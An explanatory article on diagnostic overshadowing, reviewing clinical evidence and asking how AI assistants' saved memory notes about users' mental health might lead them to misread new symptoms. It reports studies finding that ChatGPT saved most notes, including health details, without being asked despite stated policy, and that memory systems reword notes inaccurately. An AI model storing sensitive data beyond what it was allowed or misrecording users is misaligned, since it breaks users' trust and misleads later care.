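# Diagnostic overshadowing in AI assistants that remember a user's vulnerability

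## What diagnostic overshadowing is, and what AI assistants remember

Diagnostic overshadowing is a medical error in which a clinician attributes a new symptom to a condition already on the patient's record and so misses its real cause. AI assistants such as ChatGPT can make the same error because they now keep notes about their users between conversations, including notes about mental health.

Suppose a user tells an assistant about having panic attacks, and the assistant saves a note. Months later, the user writes that their chest goes tight on the stairs and asks what to do about it. Panic can cause chest tightness, but so can narrowed arteries that starve the heart of blood during effort, and tightness that comes on with climbing is a textbook reason to see a doctor. Without the note, the assistant would have only the reported symptom to work from. The note makes panic an available explanation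 before anyone has asked whether the tightness stops when the user rests, so the assistant may suggest a breathing exercise.

The note is of some use here, because someone who has had panic attacks is more likely than a stranger to be having another one. If this does turn out to be panic, nobody has made a mistake. Liberati, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic inequalities relating to physical healthcare among people with mental health conditions*, a review that found more missed and late diagnoses in this group, class overshadowing as a form of diagnostic error. They define such an error as a failure to establish the cause of a health problem accurately and in time, ideally confirmed by a later test. During the conversation, it can therefore be impossible to tell overshadowing from a correct guess, but one can check whether the search for other causes stopped early because of the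 old condition.

### How the term widened

Reiss, Levitan and Szyszko used the term "diagnostic overshadowing" in 1982 to describe how clinicians missed mental illness in people with intellectual disabilities because they took its signs for part of the disability. For example, a man with an intellectual disability stops eating and no longer leaves his room because he has depression, but the staff write "behaviour" in his file.

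About twenty-five years later, writers began applying the term to psychiatric patients with physical illnesses, according to Hallyburton's (2022) *Diagnostic overshadowing*, which traced its use in the health literature. A 2006 report by Britain's Disability Rights Commission applied it to both groups. A 2008 editorial by Jones, Howard and Thornicroft defined it as a "process by which physical symptoms are misattributed to mental illness", a definition many later authors repeat. Since then, writers have also used the term when a known mental illness hides a second one, or when one physical condition hides another, such as a mobility disability hiding a cancer.

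It is debatable whether all of this is one phenomenon. Molloy, Munro and Pope called the original version, which concerned intellectual disability, a "different phenomenon", and Hallyburton left it out of the formal analysis. But the Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, applies the term to virtually any patient with an existing diagnosis or condition in *Diagnostic overshadowing among groups experiencing health disparities* (2022). It also lists people with low health literacy and people who identify as LGBTQ among those at risk, though neither low health literacy nor being LGBTQ is an illness.

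The wide sense is the one that fits an assistant, because a program can save the words "has panic attacks" after a single remark, even if nobody has diagnosed panic disorder. A *vulnerability label* here means any stored statement that a user has a condition or is at risk, whether it is based on a psychiatrist's diagnosis or the user's own guess.

The Joint Commission's alert opens with a patient's account of diagnostic overshadowing. A 42-year-old woman with a mental illness diagnosis saw a gastroenterologist about nausea and stomach pain. The doctor diagnosed functional abdominal pain syndrome and told her she would have to learn to live with it. She later learned that this diagnosis attributed the pain to her mental and emotional state. She lost weight for months, which triggered anorexia, before a second gastroenterologist ran a breath test and found an overgrowth of bacteria in her small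 intestine. She still takes her psychiatric medication and is tempted to leave it off the list she gives new doctors. A user who notices that an assistant attributes every complaint to panic has much the same reason to stop telling it things.

### Anchoring, premature closure and stigma

Doctors also use the terms anchoring and premature closure for what may have gone wrong at that first appointment. Anchoring means relying on a first impression even after contrary information has come in, and premature closure means ending the investigation once there is a diagnosis. Neither requires an old diagnosis, since a doctor can anchor on the first thing a new patient mentions. In overshadowing, the explanation comes from what is already known about the patient, and anchoring and premature closure are two ways that can happen.

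*Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to showing the whole sequence. The researchers gave 58 fourth-year medical students 12 written cases based on real patients. They put a conspicuous but misleading detail at the start of some cases and at the end of others, and left it out of the rest. In one case, a lawyer with abdominal pain has cirrhosis of the liver, and the history mentions an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier. The researchers counted "recurrent prostate cancer" as the mistake prompted by the misleading detail, an error very close to diagnostic overshadowing.

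On a scale from 0 to 1, the students' average accuracy was 0.27 without the detail, 0.17 with the detail at the end and 0.11 with the detail at the start. They also read the text significantly faster, at 0.44 seconds per word against 0.49, but only when the detail came first. Al Essa and colleagues interpret this as premature closure happening while the students read.

The result is less clear than it looks. The difference in accuracy between the early and the late misleading detail was not statistically significant, the students found the cases very hard even without that detail, and the instructions told them to work fast because first impressions are often correct. The researchers acknowledge that students may also have read faster because they were only confirming a guess. They still conclude that premature closure is a consequence of the misleading information, not a bias in its own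 right. This matters for software because, if they are right, telling a reader to keep an open mind addresses the wrong problem, and what the reader sees, and when, matters more. They also cite earlier work in which the effect did not appear in physicians who knew which findings distinguish similar diseases. That counts in favour of language models, which have a great deal of medicine in their training text, provided they use it.

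Stigma, unlike overshadowing, is a social devaluation of people with mental illness that extends well beyond hospitals. Schäfer, Mües and colleagues (2026), in *Although I'm mentally ill*, interviewed 85 patients, carers, professionals and managers in Austria, Greece, Poland and Spain, and in all four countries heard about health workers who did not take patients seriously. They treat stigma as a main cause of overshadowing but distinguish it from overshadowing itself, which happens in clinical decisions and to which gaps in training or the way a health system works can also contribute. Hallyburton distinguishes the two less sharply, arguing that the stigma hides the other illness more than the diagnosis does.

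A language model could plausibly commit diagnostic overshadowing if all it takes is a record and a hasty inference, but it isn't clear that a program could if it takes contempt or fear. The student experiment favours the view that a record and a hasty inference are enough, since an old prostate operation carries little of the stigma of mental illness and still goes with the same kind of mistake.

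### Context and memory

A language model, the program behind an assistant like ChatGPT, takes in text and generates what comes next. The text it takes in is its *context*, which contains the company's instructions, the conversation so far and the user's newest message. The context has a maximum size, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). *AgentMemBench* (2026) gives limits of 128,000 tokens for GPT-4 Turbo and 200,000 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models, and compares the context to a person's working memory.

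When the conversation ends, the system discards the model's internal state. Nothing the user said carries over to the next conversation unless something puts it back, as *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) explains. Memory between conversations is this putting back. Software saves text about the user outside the model and inserts it into the context later on. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, write the simplest arrangement, common in deployed systems, as

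$$p = [M \parallel q]$$

Here $M$ is all the saved notes about the user, $q$ is the new question, and the bars mean that one text follows the other. The model generates its reply from all of $p$. For the user on the stairs, $M$ might contain "has panic attacks" alongside "is vegetarian" and "is learning Spanish", and $q$ is the message about their chest.

According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved notes, and a background process now compiles it from many past chats. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists files and connected apps such as Gmail as other possible sources. It also warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

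A *memory note* is a short text that an assistant saves to personalise later conversations. A *risk flag* is a stored marker meant to make whoever reads it more cautious with the person. The clearest example of a risk flag is the safety summary, a short note about earlier safety-relevant context, which OpenAI introduced in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A model trained for safety reasoning writes these summaries, OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. For now, the work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Turning memory off does not turn off this kind of use, because OpenAI keeps it separate from the personalisation settings.

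The two kinds of label can contain the same words. Going by OpenAI's description, a line about panic attacks would normally be a memory note, because safety summaries don't cover panic on its own. The line may still make the model's replies more cautious.

OpenAI justifies the summaries by pointing out that a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something very different next to earlier signs of distress. Someone who wrote about suicide last week and asks about overdoses today should not get the same answer as a pharmacology student. But reading a new message in the light of an old one also causes the mistake on the stairs, so a system can't stop doing this without losing the protection.

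### How far the comparison with the clinic goes

The comparison fits best at the start of an encounter. Clarke, Dusome and Hughes, who held focus groups with emergency patients in Canada, described overshadowing as triage "based on history rather than on presentation". A model with a memory note at the start of its context also receives the history first. The note's position may add to the effect, because *AgentMemBench* reports that models retrieve information less reliably when it is far from both ends of a long context, and a note at the start is not.

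Clinicians disagree about what such labels do. Hallyburton lists the "flagging" of health records as a contributor to overshadowing. The Joint Commission recommends more flagging as a remedy, with prompts in electronic records that tell clinicians about a patient's disabilities and remind them of necessary tests. Both could be right, depending on whether clinicians respond to a flag by ordering a test or by skipping it.

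A family doctor interviewed for *General practitioners' experiences of providing somatic care* described the safeguard against overshadowing as taking the symptoms seriously and doing "a physical examination". An assistant can't examine the user. It can ask questions and send the user to someone who can, so its version of the error will often be a failure to send them. A doctor with the wrong theory may still hear a heart murmur and reconsider, but an assistant usually has only the user's words, and the label affects how it interprets them.

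Doctors also owe their patients a duty of care, and they have a routine for meeting it called differential diagnosis, in which they list the conditions that could explain a symptom and then rule them out. The Joint Commission's chief medical officer described overshadowing as a departure from that routine. A general-purpose assistant has no such routine. People turn to these systems for mental health support when cost, distance or stigma keeps them from a clinic, according to *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), although the systems were not designed for clinical use. Anvari and Wehbe (2025), in *Therapeutic AI and the Hidden Risks of Over-Disclosure*, add that such conversations often lack a clear structure for what information a system collects and how it stores or reuses that information.

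An AI assistant has an easier job than a clinician in one respect, because it can let people finish describing their concerns. Hurry is a recurring cause of overshadowing in clinics, and the Joint Commission cites a study in which clinicians asked patients about their concerns and then interrupted them after a median of 11 seconds.

The last difference is that clinicians mostly consult a hospital record for medical purposes, whereas a memory note about panic attacks can enter a conversation about a cover letter or a quarrel with a landlord. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models questions from one area of life together with irrelevant notes from others, and the median rate at which the notes inappropriately influenced the answers was 53%. Nobody can therefore assume that a health note will affect only health questions, but 53% is not an estimate of how often ordinary users encounter the problem,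 because the researchers had searched for combinations that make models fail.

Two questions remain. How does a label cause later statements to be taken as evidence for it, so that even "this feels nothing like my panic attacks" can pass for another sign of anxiety? And should labels expire, meaning that they stop having any effect after a set time unless renewed? The panic attacks may have been limited to one bad month three years ago, or they may have come back last week.

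## What happens to patients whose records carry a psychiatric label

In most studies that have made the comparison, doctors diagnosed physical illness later, or missed it more often, in people with a mental health condition than in people without one. It is harder to tell how much of this is diagnostic overshadowing, because a diagnosis can be late for several reasons and hospital databases mostly record only the delay.

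Liberati and colleagues found 79 relevant studies published between 2002 and 2024, but only 37 had a sound comparison group of people without a mental health condition. In 29 of those, people with a mental health condition had a significantly higher risk of a missed or late diagnosis.

In 23 of the 37, however, the researchers could not separate what clinicians did from what patients did. Baillargeon and colleagues, for example, studied 80,670 Americans with colon cancer. The cancer was first found at autopsy in 4.4% of those with a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 1.1% of the rest. Some of these people may have told a doctor about bleeding or weight loss and been told it was stress, while others may never have seen a doctor about their symptoms. Liberati and colleagues list reasons why people with mental health conditions may seek help late, including the condition itself, the cost,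 and the expectation that nobody will take them seriously. This last reason is hard to attribute to the patient alone, because someone who stays away after a doctor dismissed their last complaint is seeking help late partly because of overshadowing.

Of 15 studies that looked at what happened after patients had reported their symptoms, 14 found some evidence of more diagnostic error among people with mental health conditions. That count includes studies with mixed results. One found no significant difference until the researchers adjusted for how many tests each doctor had ordered. Another found a delay in diagnosing breast cancer among women with anxiety and depression, but not among women with mental health conditions in general.

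Only one of the 15 studies, by Fernholm and colleagues in Sweden, used cases in which medically trained reviewers had confirmed an error. Patients with psychiatric diagnoses had nearly twice the odds of suffering preventable harm, but that figure covers all preventable harm, and 46% of the cases involved a diagnostic error. In the other studies, the error is inferred from the timing, which is usually reasonable.

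### The same patient with and without the label

Experiments avoid most of these problems because researchers can show clinicians identical patients and change only the label, as two of the 15 studies did.

McDonald and colleagues (2003) asked 60 nurses to read about a man who might be having a heart attack. Some also read that he took medication for anxiety, and others that he took medication for schizophrenia. The researchers told all the nurses that the study was about clinical decision-making, so that they would be less likely to think about stereotypes. Nurses who read nothing about psychiatric medication put the chance of a heart attack at 50.6% on average, compared with 35.0% for those who read about the schizophrenia medication.

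The man was fictional, so neither estimate can be checked, but the drop is surprising. According to a review cited by Liberati and colleagues, people with mental health conditions have 1.4 to 2 times the general population's risk of obesity, diabetes and cardiovascular disease. Knowing about the schizophrenia should therefore have made the nurses think a heart attack was more likely, unless they believed that people with schizophrenia often report chest pain for other reasons.

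The anxiety medication made almost no difference, with nurses in that group estimating 49.5%. This suggests that a note about panic attacks may not do the same damage as a note about psychosis. But with 60 nurses in three groups and widely scattered answers, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

Hospital records suggest that doctors may be more likely to miss a heart attack in patients with anxiety. Sharp and colleagues (2022) studied 44,473 hospital encounters for heart attack in one American health system. They counted a heart attack as missed if, in the previous 30 days, the patient had left the emergency department with a diagnosis of nonspecific chest pain or breathlessness. This had happened to 1.9% of the patients with anxiety and 1.2% of the comparison group, a difference of about seven in every thousand heart attacks. Some of those earlier visits may have been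 unrelated to the heart attack. Still, this is the closest that this research comes to the case of an AI assistant's user whose chest tightens on the stairs.

The studies don't agree on which psychiatric labels do the most harm. Schizophrenia did more harm than anxiety in the nurses' experiment, but anxiety and depression did more harm than psychotic disorders in the breast cancer study. Sharp and colleagues also found slightly more missed heart attacks with anxiety and mood disorders than with schizophrenia. Schizophrenia is among the most stigmatised diagnoses, so if stigma alone caused the errors, it should do the most harm in nearly every study.

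The other experiment, by Isbell and colleagues (2023), provides more evidence about how the error happens. They gave 59 physicians a complicated case of pernicious anaemia, a blood disorder caused by a failure to absorb vitamin B12. For 27 of the physicians, the case also mentioned that the patient had depression. Of those 27, 40.7% reached the right diagnosis, compared with 59.4% of the other 32. With so few physicians, a gap of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

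Among physicians who ordered relatively few tests, the mention of depression cut the odds of a correct diagnosis to about a tenth of what they were without it, but it had no detectable effect among those who ordered many. The physicians chose how many tests to order, so those who ordered more may simply have been more careful. Still, the pattern fits the idea that a label does harm by ending the search early, and that a doctor who keeps looking can know about the depression without being misled by it.

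### Delays in diagnosing cancer

The cancer studies measure the harm in days of delay in diagnosis. *Mental Health Morbidities and Time to Cancer Diagnosis Among Adults* (Benitez Majano, Lyratzopoulos and colleagues, 2022) traced 3,766 people in England with colon cancer back to the first relevant symptom in their family doctor's records. About one in six had a recorded mental health condition, nearly always anxiety or depression.

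Of the patients studied, 2,115 had a red-flag symptom, meaning rectal bleeding, a change in bowel habit or anaemia. Their median wait from the first record of such a symptom to the cancer diagnosis was 326 days if they had a mental health condition and 133 days if they did not. According to earlier work that the researchers cite, a four-month delay may be linked to a 20% reduction in ten-year survival.

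Factors other than the psychiatric label explain part of the gap. The patients with mental health conditions were generally older and poorer and had more physical illnesses, all of which are associated with longer waits. After adjusting for such differences, Benitez Majano and colleagues estimated a median wait of 224 days with a mental health condition and 126 without. Both estimates are for a reference patient, a man aged 55 to 64 from the least deprived fifth of the population, with no other illnesses. The adjusted gap is about half the raw one, but still more than three months.

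The delay in diagnosis was measured from when the family doctor recorded the symptom, so late presentation can't explain it. These patients weren't avoiding their doctors either. In the whole sample, 88% of those with a mental health condition had seen their family doctor at least ten times in the year before the diagnosis, compared with 68% of the others. Yet among patients with red-flag symptoms, 30.5% of those with a mental health condition reached a specialist through the fast-track route for suspected cancer, compared with 42.3% of the others. They were also more likely to learn of the cancer in an emergency (29.2% compared with 18.1%).

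Patients can still contribute to a delay after reporting a symptom. Benitez Majano and colleagues mention that some may be too anxious to have a colonoscopy, and that both doctor and patient may have more pressing problems to deal with in a short appointment. Ten visits a year may therefore give a doctor fewer than ten chances to notice the bleeding.

In the same study, patients with irritable bowel syndrome or diverticular disease on record, both benign conditions of the gut, had an adjusted median wait of 217 days, nearly as long as the 224 days for patients with a mental health condition. Irritable bowel syndrome carries little stigma. But both kinds of label offer a harmless explanation for bowel symptoms, which may be enough to slow a diagnosis even without stigma.

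In *Inequities in the Time to Colon Cancer Diagnosis*, Gorodensky, Davis and colleagues (2025) studied 42,143 people with colon cancer in Ontario, Canada, of whom 1,259 had a history of severe psychiatric illness such as schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or major depression. Among patients who came in with symptoms, the median time to diagnosis was 48 days longer for people whose psychiatric care had been outside hospital and 55 days longer for people who had been psychiatric inpatients. Time to diagnosis did not differ when the path to diagnosis began with a routine test and no recorded symptom.

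This would be expected if the delay arises when somebody has to decide what a symptom means. A positive screening test leads to the next test whatever else is in the file, whereas stomach pain has to be interpreted. But people who turn up for routine tests may also be those whose psychiatric illness interferes least with their lives, and only 155 patients with severe psychiatric illness were diagnosed that way. Gorodensky and colleagues also chose not to adjust for income or other illnesses, because they regard these as part of how psychiatric illness leads to worse care. Their figures of 48 and 55 days therefore include any delay that comes from poverty or other illnesses.

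The figures for oesophageal cancer need more caution. O'Rourke and colleagues (2008) studied 160 American veterans and found a median time to diagnosis of 90 days in those with a psychiatric illness and 35 days in those without. The cancer had already spread in 37% of the first group and 18% of the second. Liberati and colleagues include this among their 15 studies of diagnostic error, but the study measured time from when patients said their symptoms began. If a veteran had trouble swallowing for two months before telling anyone, those two months would be counted, so some of the 55-day difference may have arisen before patients reported their symptoms.

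Other studies found much smaller delays. Mounce and colleagues, also using English family doctors' records, found that people with anxiety or depression waited nine days longer for a colorectal cancer diagnosis. In the Netherlands, van Hout and colleagues found that patients with a mental health condition waited longer for their family doctor to refer them, but no longer than others once a specialist had taken over. This suggests that the delay arises with the family doctor, who hears the symptom first and may know the patient's history best. But the evidence is weak, because only 11 of the 197 Dutch patients had a mental health condition.

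All of these studies included only people who turned out to have cancer. They left out patients with anxiety whose stomach pain really was caused by anxiety, and whom a doctor rightly spared a colonoscopy. The studies can therefore show the harm a psychiatric label does when it misleads doctors, but not how often it helps them.

### Studies that found no difference

Several research teams looked for the same pattern and didn't find it. Iachina and colleagues compared 508 Danish lung cancer patients who had received hospital care for depression with 27,234 who had not, and the investigation took equally long in both groups. This large study is the only one of the 15 with no sign of extra error. In another Danish study, Puntervold and colleagues examined autopsies of 106 people with schizophrenia and 105 people with no mental illness, and found undiagnosed disease in both groups, with no significant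 difference between them.

In Spain, Castillo-Sanchez and colleagues found that patients with schizophrenia were slightly less likely than others to have undiagnosed high blood pressure, the reverse of the usual result. They attribute this to a screening programme. Liberati and colleagues report a similar explanation for some of the other null results: people with a psychiatric diagnosis may see doctors more often and have more routine checks, which can offset any effect of the label.

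The English colon cancer patients saw their doctors often and still waited longer, which is a reason to doubt that frequent visits are enough. Routine checks are more promising because measuring everyone's blood pressure, or sending everyone a bowel test, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about why the patient feels unwell. If that is the explanation, an assistant could reduce the risk by asking the same few questions about chest tightness whatever its notes contain.

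### What clinicians and patients report

Some clinicians don't accept that overshadowing happens. Van Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues interviewed 25 staff in British emergency departments, and Hallyburton lists disagreement over whether it occurs as one of the themes. Stigma, fear of people with mental illness, and lack of time also came up in the interviews. Family doctors in *General practitioners' experiences of providing somatic care* recognised the problem, but some of their examples were about other doctors. They described having to explain to specialists that they had referred a patient for a physical complaint, not the mental illness.

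A clinician's denial of diagnostic overshadowing is weak evidence, because a doctor who attributes a pain to anxiety and sends the patient home will often never learn the outcome. This is especially true in an emergency department, where the patient may go somewhere else next time. Patients' accounts are biased in the opposite direction, because people remember and report the times the doctor turned out to be wrong.

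*Seeing the complete picture* (Molloy, Brand and colleagues, 2021) reviewed six interview studies covering 75 health professionals and 53 patients. The professionals said that a four-hour limit for dealing with each emergency patient pushed them to settle early on either a medical or a psychiatric explanation. Some had discharged distressed patients quickly out of kindness, because the loud, crowded department was making the patients worse. Others found it hard to take a history from someone who was withdrawn or confused, or kept the examination short because they feared violence. Patients sometimes couldn't tell whether what they felt was physical or mental.

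Molloy and colleagues quote an earlier editorial that calls the unconscious-bias explanation "too simplistic", and these accounts support that criticism. They also weaken the comparison with AI. An assistant is not rushed or afraid of being hit, so if those pressures cause most of the delays in hospitals, the same label might do less harm in its notes.

A professional recalled a patient with recurring abdominal pain who noticed that whenever staff described him to each other, they began with "He is a known schizophrenic". The patient feared that people would then overlook his physical health, and the professional thought he was right. This account does apply to AI assistants with memory, because an assistant likewise receives the note about a user before the user's complaint.

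The label can also alter care after admission. *Nurses' Experiences of Pain Management for Patients With Diagnosed Mental Health Conditions*, a 2026 review, describes research in which nurses assessed pain promptly on arrival but often treated it as secondary once a patient had a psychiatric label. Another study in the review found that patients with mental health diagnoses received fewer pain assessments than medical patients.

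One person interviewed by Schäfer and colleagues, whose records listed borderline personality disorder and cannabis abuse, felt they had no chance with the youth welfare office or the courts once the diagnosis came out. The researchers class this as a wider bias rather than overshadowing in the strict sense, because there was no symptom to misread.

### Rosenhan's pseudopatients

David Rosenhan's *On Being Sane in Insane Places* (1973) is the best-known account of a psychiatric label changing how people interpret behaviour, and also one of the least reliable. It describes how eight people with no serious psychiatric history, including Rosenhan, got into 12 American hospitals by complaining of voices that said "empty", "hollow" and "thud". Once on the ward, they stopped pretending and told staff that the voices were gone. They stayed for 7 to 52 days, with an average of 19.

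Nearly all of them were diagnosed with schizophrenia and left with the same diagnosis "in remission". The exception was at the one private hospital. Scull (2023) notes that it chose manic-depression, a relatively favourable diagnosis.

The pseudopatients took notes throughout their stays, and soon did so quite openly. According to Rosenhan, the staff never suspected them, and nurses recorded one man's writing as a behaviour without asking him what he was writing. But during the first three stays, 35 of the 118 patients on the admissions wards voiced suspicions, and some guessed from the notebooks that the newcomer was a journalist or a professor. Rosenhan concluded that a patient labelled schizophrenic was "stuck with that label".

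Critics replied within months. As Ruscio (2015) recounts, they accused Rosenhan of using faulty methods, ignoring relevant data and drawing the wrong conclusions, and the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer set out the case at length in 1976. Spitzer pointed out that hospitals very rarely discharged patients with schizophrenia as "in remission", so the phrase suggested to him that staff had noticed how normally the pseudopatients were behaving. Rosenhan's paper gives this some support, since it quotes nursing reports that described them as "friendly" and "cooperative" and recorded nothing abnormal. It is also hard to blame a doctor for admitting someone who reports hearing voices.

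Decades later, the journalist Susannah Cahalan reopened Rosenhan's files and found the study full of inconsistencies, according to Distillations, the Science History Institute's podcast. In her book *The Great Pretender* (2019), she reports that Rosenhan told the admitting hospital about much more than the voices, including thoughts of suicide, and that he left out a participant who had a good experience on the ward. If so, the doctors were responding to a man who sounded sicker than the paper describes, and the published accounts are selective. The study shouldn't count as evidence about labels. McDonald's study of 60 nurses is less famous, but it shows a label changing a judgement under repeatable conditions.

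### Icons and behavioural flags

Hospital software can now show a label beside the patient's name, whereas in Rosenhan's day it sat in a paper file. Healthcare Innovation's *Is it Unethical to Identify Patients as "Frequent Flyers"* (2016) describes an article in the medical journal *JAMA* in which Michelle Joy, Timothy Clement and Dominic Sisti objected to one such label. It is a small aeroplane that marks patients who visit often, and its colour depends on how often they come. "Frequent flyer" is hospital slang, and clinicians often assume that a patient they call one is difficult, wants drugs or is faking.

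Joy, Clement and Sisti argue that the aeroplane icon encourages overshadowing, because a clinician who sees it first may take a real physical symptom less seriously and delay a test. They accept that clinicians need to know about earlier visits, but argue that understanding those visits means reading why the patient came each time, and that a symbol on the opening page makes it easy to skip that reading. They base their argument on what is known about bias in general, and did not measure whether patients with the icon received worse care.

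Figures exist for a different sort of label, the behavioural flag, which warns staff that a patient has been threatening or disruptive. It is a risk flag in the sense used here, although it is meant to protect staff, not the patient. *Prevalence of Behavioral Flags in the Electronic Health Record* (Agarwal, Seeburger and colleagues, 2023) reports that about three-quarters of emergency nurses have been physically assaulted at some point in their careers.

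Agarwal and colleagues examined 426,858 visits to three emergency departments in Philadelphia between 2017 and 2019. Any member of the clinical staff could place a flag, but only 683 of about 195,600 patients had one. The rate was 4.0 per 1,000 among Black patients and 2.4 per 1,000 among White patients. The difference remained after adjusting for age, sex, time of arrival and other features of the visit. The researchers did not know who placed each flag or what had happened beforehand, so they could not say how much of the difference came from racial bias.

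Clinicians ordered fewer laboratory tests, scans and medicines for flagged patients, who were also more likely to leave against medical advice or before anyone had seen them. The smaller number of orders may not mean that the flag made staff less willing to order care, because 9.8% of flagged visits fell into the least urgent category, against 3.0% of the others, and people with minor problems need fewer tests. Patients who leave early also miss tests that a doctor might have ordered later.

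Among flagged patients, Black patients waited a median of 42 minutes to see a clinician, compared with 33 minutes for White patients. The Black patients had no laboratory tests in 43.4% of their visits, compared with 36.7% for the White patients. Agarwal and colleagues consider these differences small. They think hospitals should focus on who gets a flag in the first place, and suggest having a team approve each flag and removing it after a set time, such as a year.

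In *Inequities in the Application of Behavioral Flags for Hospitalized Pediatric Patients*, Edwell, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 55,865 hospital encounters over nine years at the University of California, San Francisco, and found behavioral flags in 236 of them. Black children had 59 flags in 4,676 encounters (12.6 per 1,000), and White children had 77 in 21,805 (3.5 per 1,000). The rate for Black children was still about twice as high after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity, insurance and length of stay. Children with government insurance, which the researchers used as a sign of lower income, had 2.6 times the rate of those with private insurance.

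More than a third of the flags, 88 of them, were in the records of babies under one year old. Some of these flags recorded that child protective services had placed a hold on the child, and Edwell and colleagues suspect that many of the others were about the parents. In those cases, the child's record would carry a label for the parents' behavior. An assistant could make a similar mistake if a mother asked about her son's panic attacks and it saved the condition as hers.

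It isn't clear that flags make staff much safer. Some researchers have found flags reasonably good at identifying patients who may become violent, but Edwell and colleagues cite a Cochrane review of the evidence, which concluded that most such measures don't reliably reduce violent incidents. At the San Francisco hospitals, a flag opened as a pop-up that staff had to close before they could continue into the child's record. During the nine years of the study, the hospitals had no guidelines on what justified a flag or when to remove one.

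## How a remark becomes a stored note and returns in later conversations

An AI assistant usually stores notes about a user automatically, often without the user noticing, whereas in the Philadelphia hospitals a member of staff had to decide to flag a patient.

Suppose the user whose chest goes tight on the stairs had earlier written, "I think I had a couple of panic attacks when we were moving house last spring. How do I get to sleep before a big day?" For that remark to affect the later conversation, the software has to select it for saving, reword it, store it, retrieve it and place it ahead of the new question. If the stored note is "User has panic attacks", it omits the date, the past tense, the house move and the user's doubt about whether these were panic attacks. Any of these details would help in judging whether panic explains the chest tightness.

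### The decision to save

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. Eighty regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, requested copies of their conversations under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated them. The researchers found 2,050 memory notes belonging to 65 of the users. ChatGPT saves a note by calling a tool named "bio", and the call is recorded in the exported data, so the researchers could match each note to the message that prompted it.

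Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT saved 96% of the notes without a request from the user. They identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", which would miss requests phrased differently. But a larger audit, Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, found the same pattern. It used a language model to label 12,112 notes from 766 users and found signs of a request in 0.6% of them.

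According to Dash and colleagues, 52% of the notes contained psychological information. This category is broader than clinical information, and 73% of the notes in it recorded a desire, which could be an ordinary preference or goal. Only 14% of them, or about 7% of all notes, recorded an emotion. One example describes a user who "has been feeling lonely at times", a state that may have passed within weeks.

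About 7% of the notes contained data that the GDPR specially protects, such as religion or health, most often health. That works out to roughly 90 health notes, spread across 35% of participants, or about 23 people if the percentage refers to the 65 who had any notes, as it seems to. These numbers are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the notes, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on personal data.

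When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's memory feature in February 2024, it said that it had steered ChatGPT away from "proactively remembering sensitive information, like your health details" unless the user asked, according to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025). Dash and colleagues found a similar assurance in OpenAI's documentation in January 2026 and concluded that the notes were not consistent with it. They don't report how many of the health notes users had requested, but users had requested only 84 notes on all subjects, so ChatGPT very probably saved most of the health notes unasked.

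The help page for OpenAI's yearly recap feature still says that ChatGPT is trained not to remember health details unless asked, but the main memory page warns that sensitive information can appear. Both statements can be true if the training often fails.

Saved health information can also be useful. Axios describes a traveller who asked ChatGPT which vaccinations to get. A nurse had suggested four, and ChatGPT added a fifth because of laboratory results the traveller had uploaded earlier. The nurse agreed.

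### The rewording

*Bi-Mem* (Mao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a memory system for language models, shows how a stored note can turn a past struggle into a present one. Its example comes from LoCoMo, a collection of long invented conversations that researchers use to test memory. A character called Caroline says that she "struggled with mental health, and support I got was really helpful". The model recorded this as "I struggled with mental health, and I am seeking help", although Caroline was describing support she had already received.

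Mao and colleagues call that note a hallucination, meaning the model made something up. Two other notes in the same example left out the hopeful part of what Caroline said. She told a friend that looking after oneself is important even if it isn't always easy, and praised the friend for doing it. One note kept only that it isn't always easy. She also talked about how much she had developed since coming out, but the other note recorded how hard it was to come out.

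The system then merges related notes into a longer summary called a scene. Caroline's scene begins with "the challenges of self-care and mental health struggles" and describes her as someone who seeks support. This makes it look as though she was talking about her own difficulties when she was encouraging a friend.

Bi-Mem has a correction step in which a model compares each scene with an overall portrait of the person. The model's instructions let it add text to the scene but not rewrite it. In Caroline's case, it added that she is empathetic and has the courage to be herself, but the mistake remained. The step did improve the system's answers to questions about the LoCoMo conversations.

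Mao and colleagues chose this example to illustrate a problem, so it can't show how often the problem occurs. They also used GPT-4o-mini and a small Qwen model, both now old, and newer models may well make fewer such mistakes. But part of the problem is that the instructions cover only keywords, a one-sentence summary and some tags, and not when something happened, how sure the speaker was or whom the remark was about. The system stores the time of each conversation but not of the events discussed in it, and the format for a scene has no place for a date. A better model might include these details without being instructed to.

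Dash and colleagues report that 84% of ChatGPT's notes were directly grounded in what users had said. But this figure measures how many of a note's words also appear in the user's history, so a false note can score fairly well. Seven of the ten words in the false note about Caroline appear in her original sentence, and the error is in the other three. The history also included earlier notes, so a new note that repeated an old mistake would count as grounded. When the researchers compared each note only with the message that had prompted it, the overlap fell to 47%.

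They also asked GPT-4o to judge whether each note followed from the user's history, which is a better test. It rated 77% of the notes as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some notes got low ratings only because the supporting text was in an uploaded file that GPT-4o didn't see. In other cases, ChatGPT had gone beyond what the user wrote. For example, when one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana."

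That guess is probably right, and harmless if it's wrong. But the same reasoning turns "what helps with panic attacks?" into "User has panic attacks", although the person may have been asking for a friend or writing a novel. Garimella found identifying details about other people, such as children, spouses and coworkers, in 703 notes from more than a quarter of the users. The software therefore often has to keep track of whom a remark is about, as when a mother asks about her son's panic attacks.

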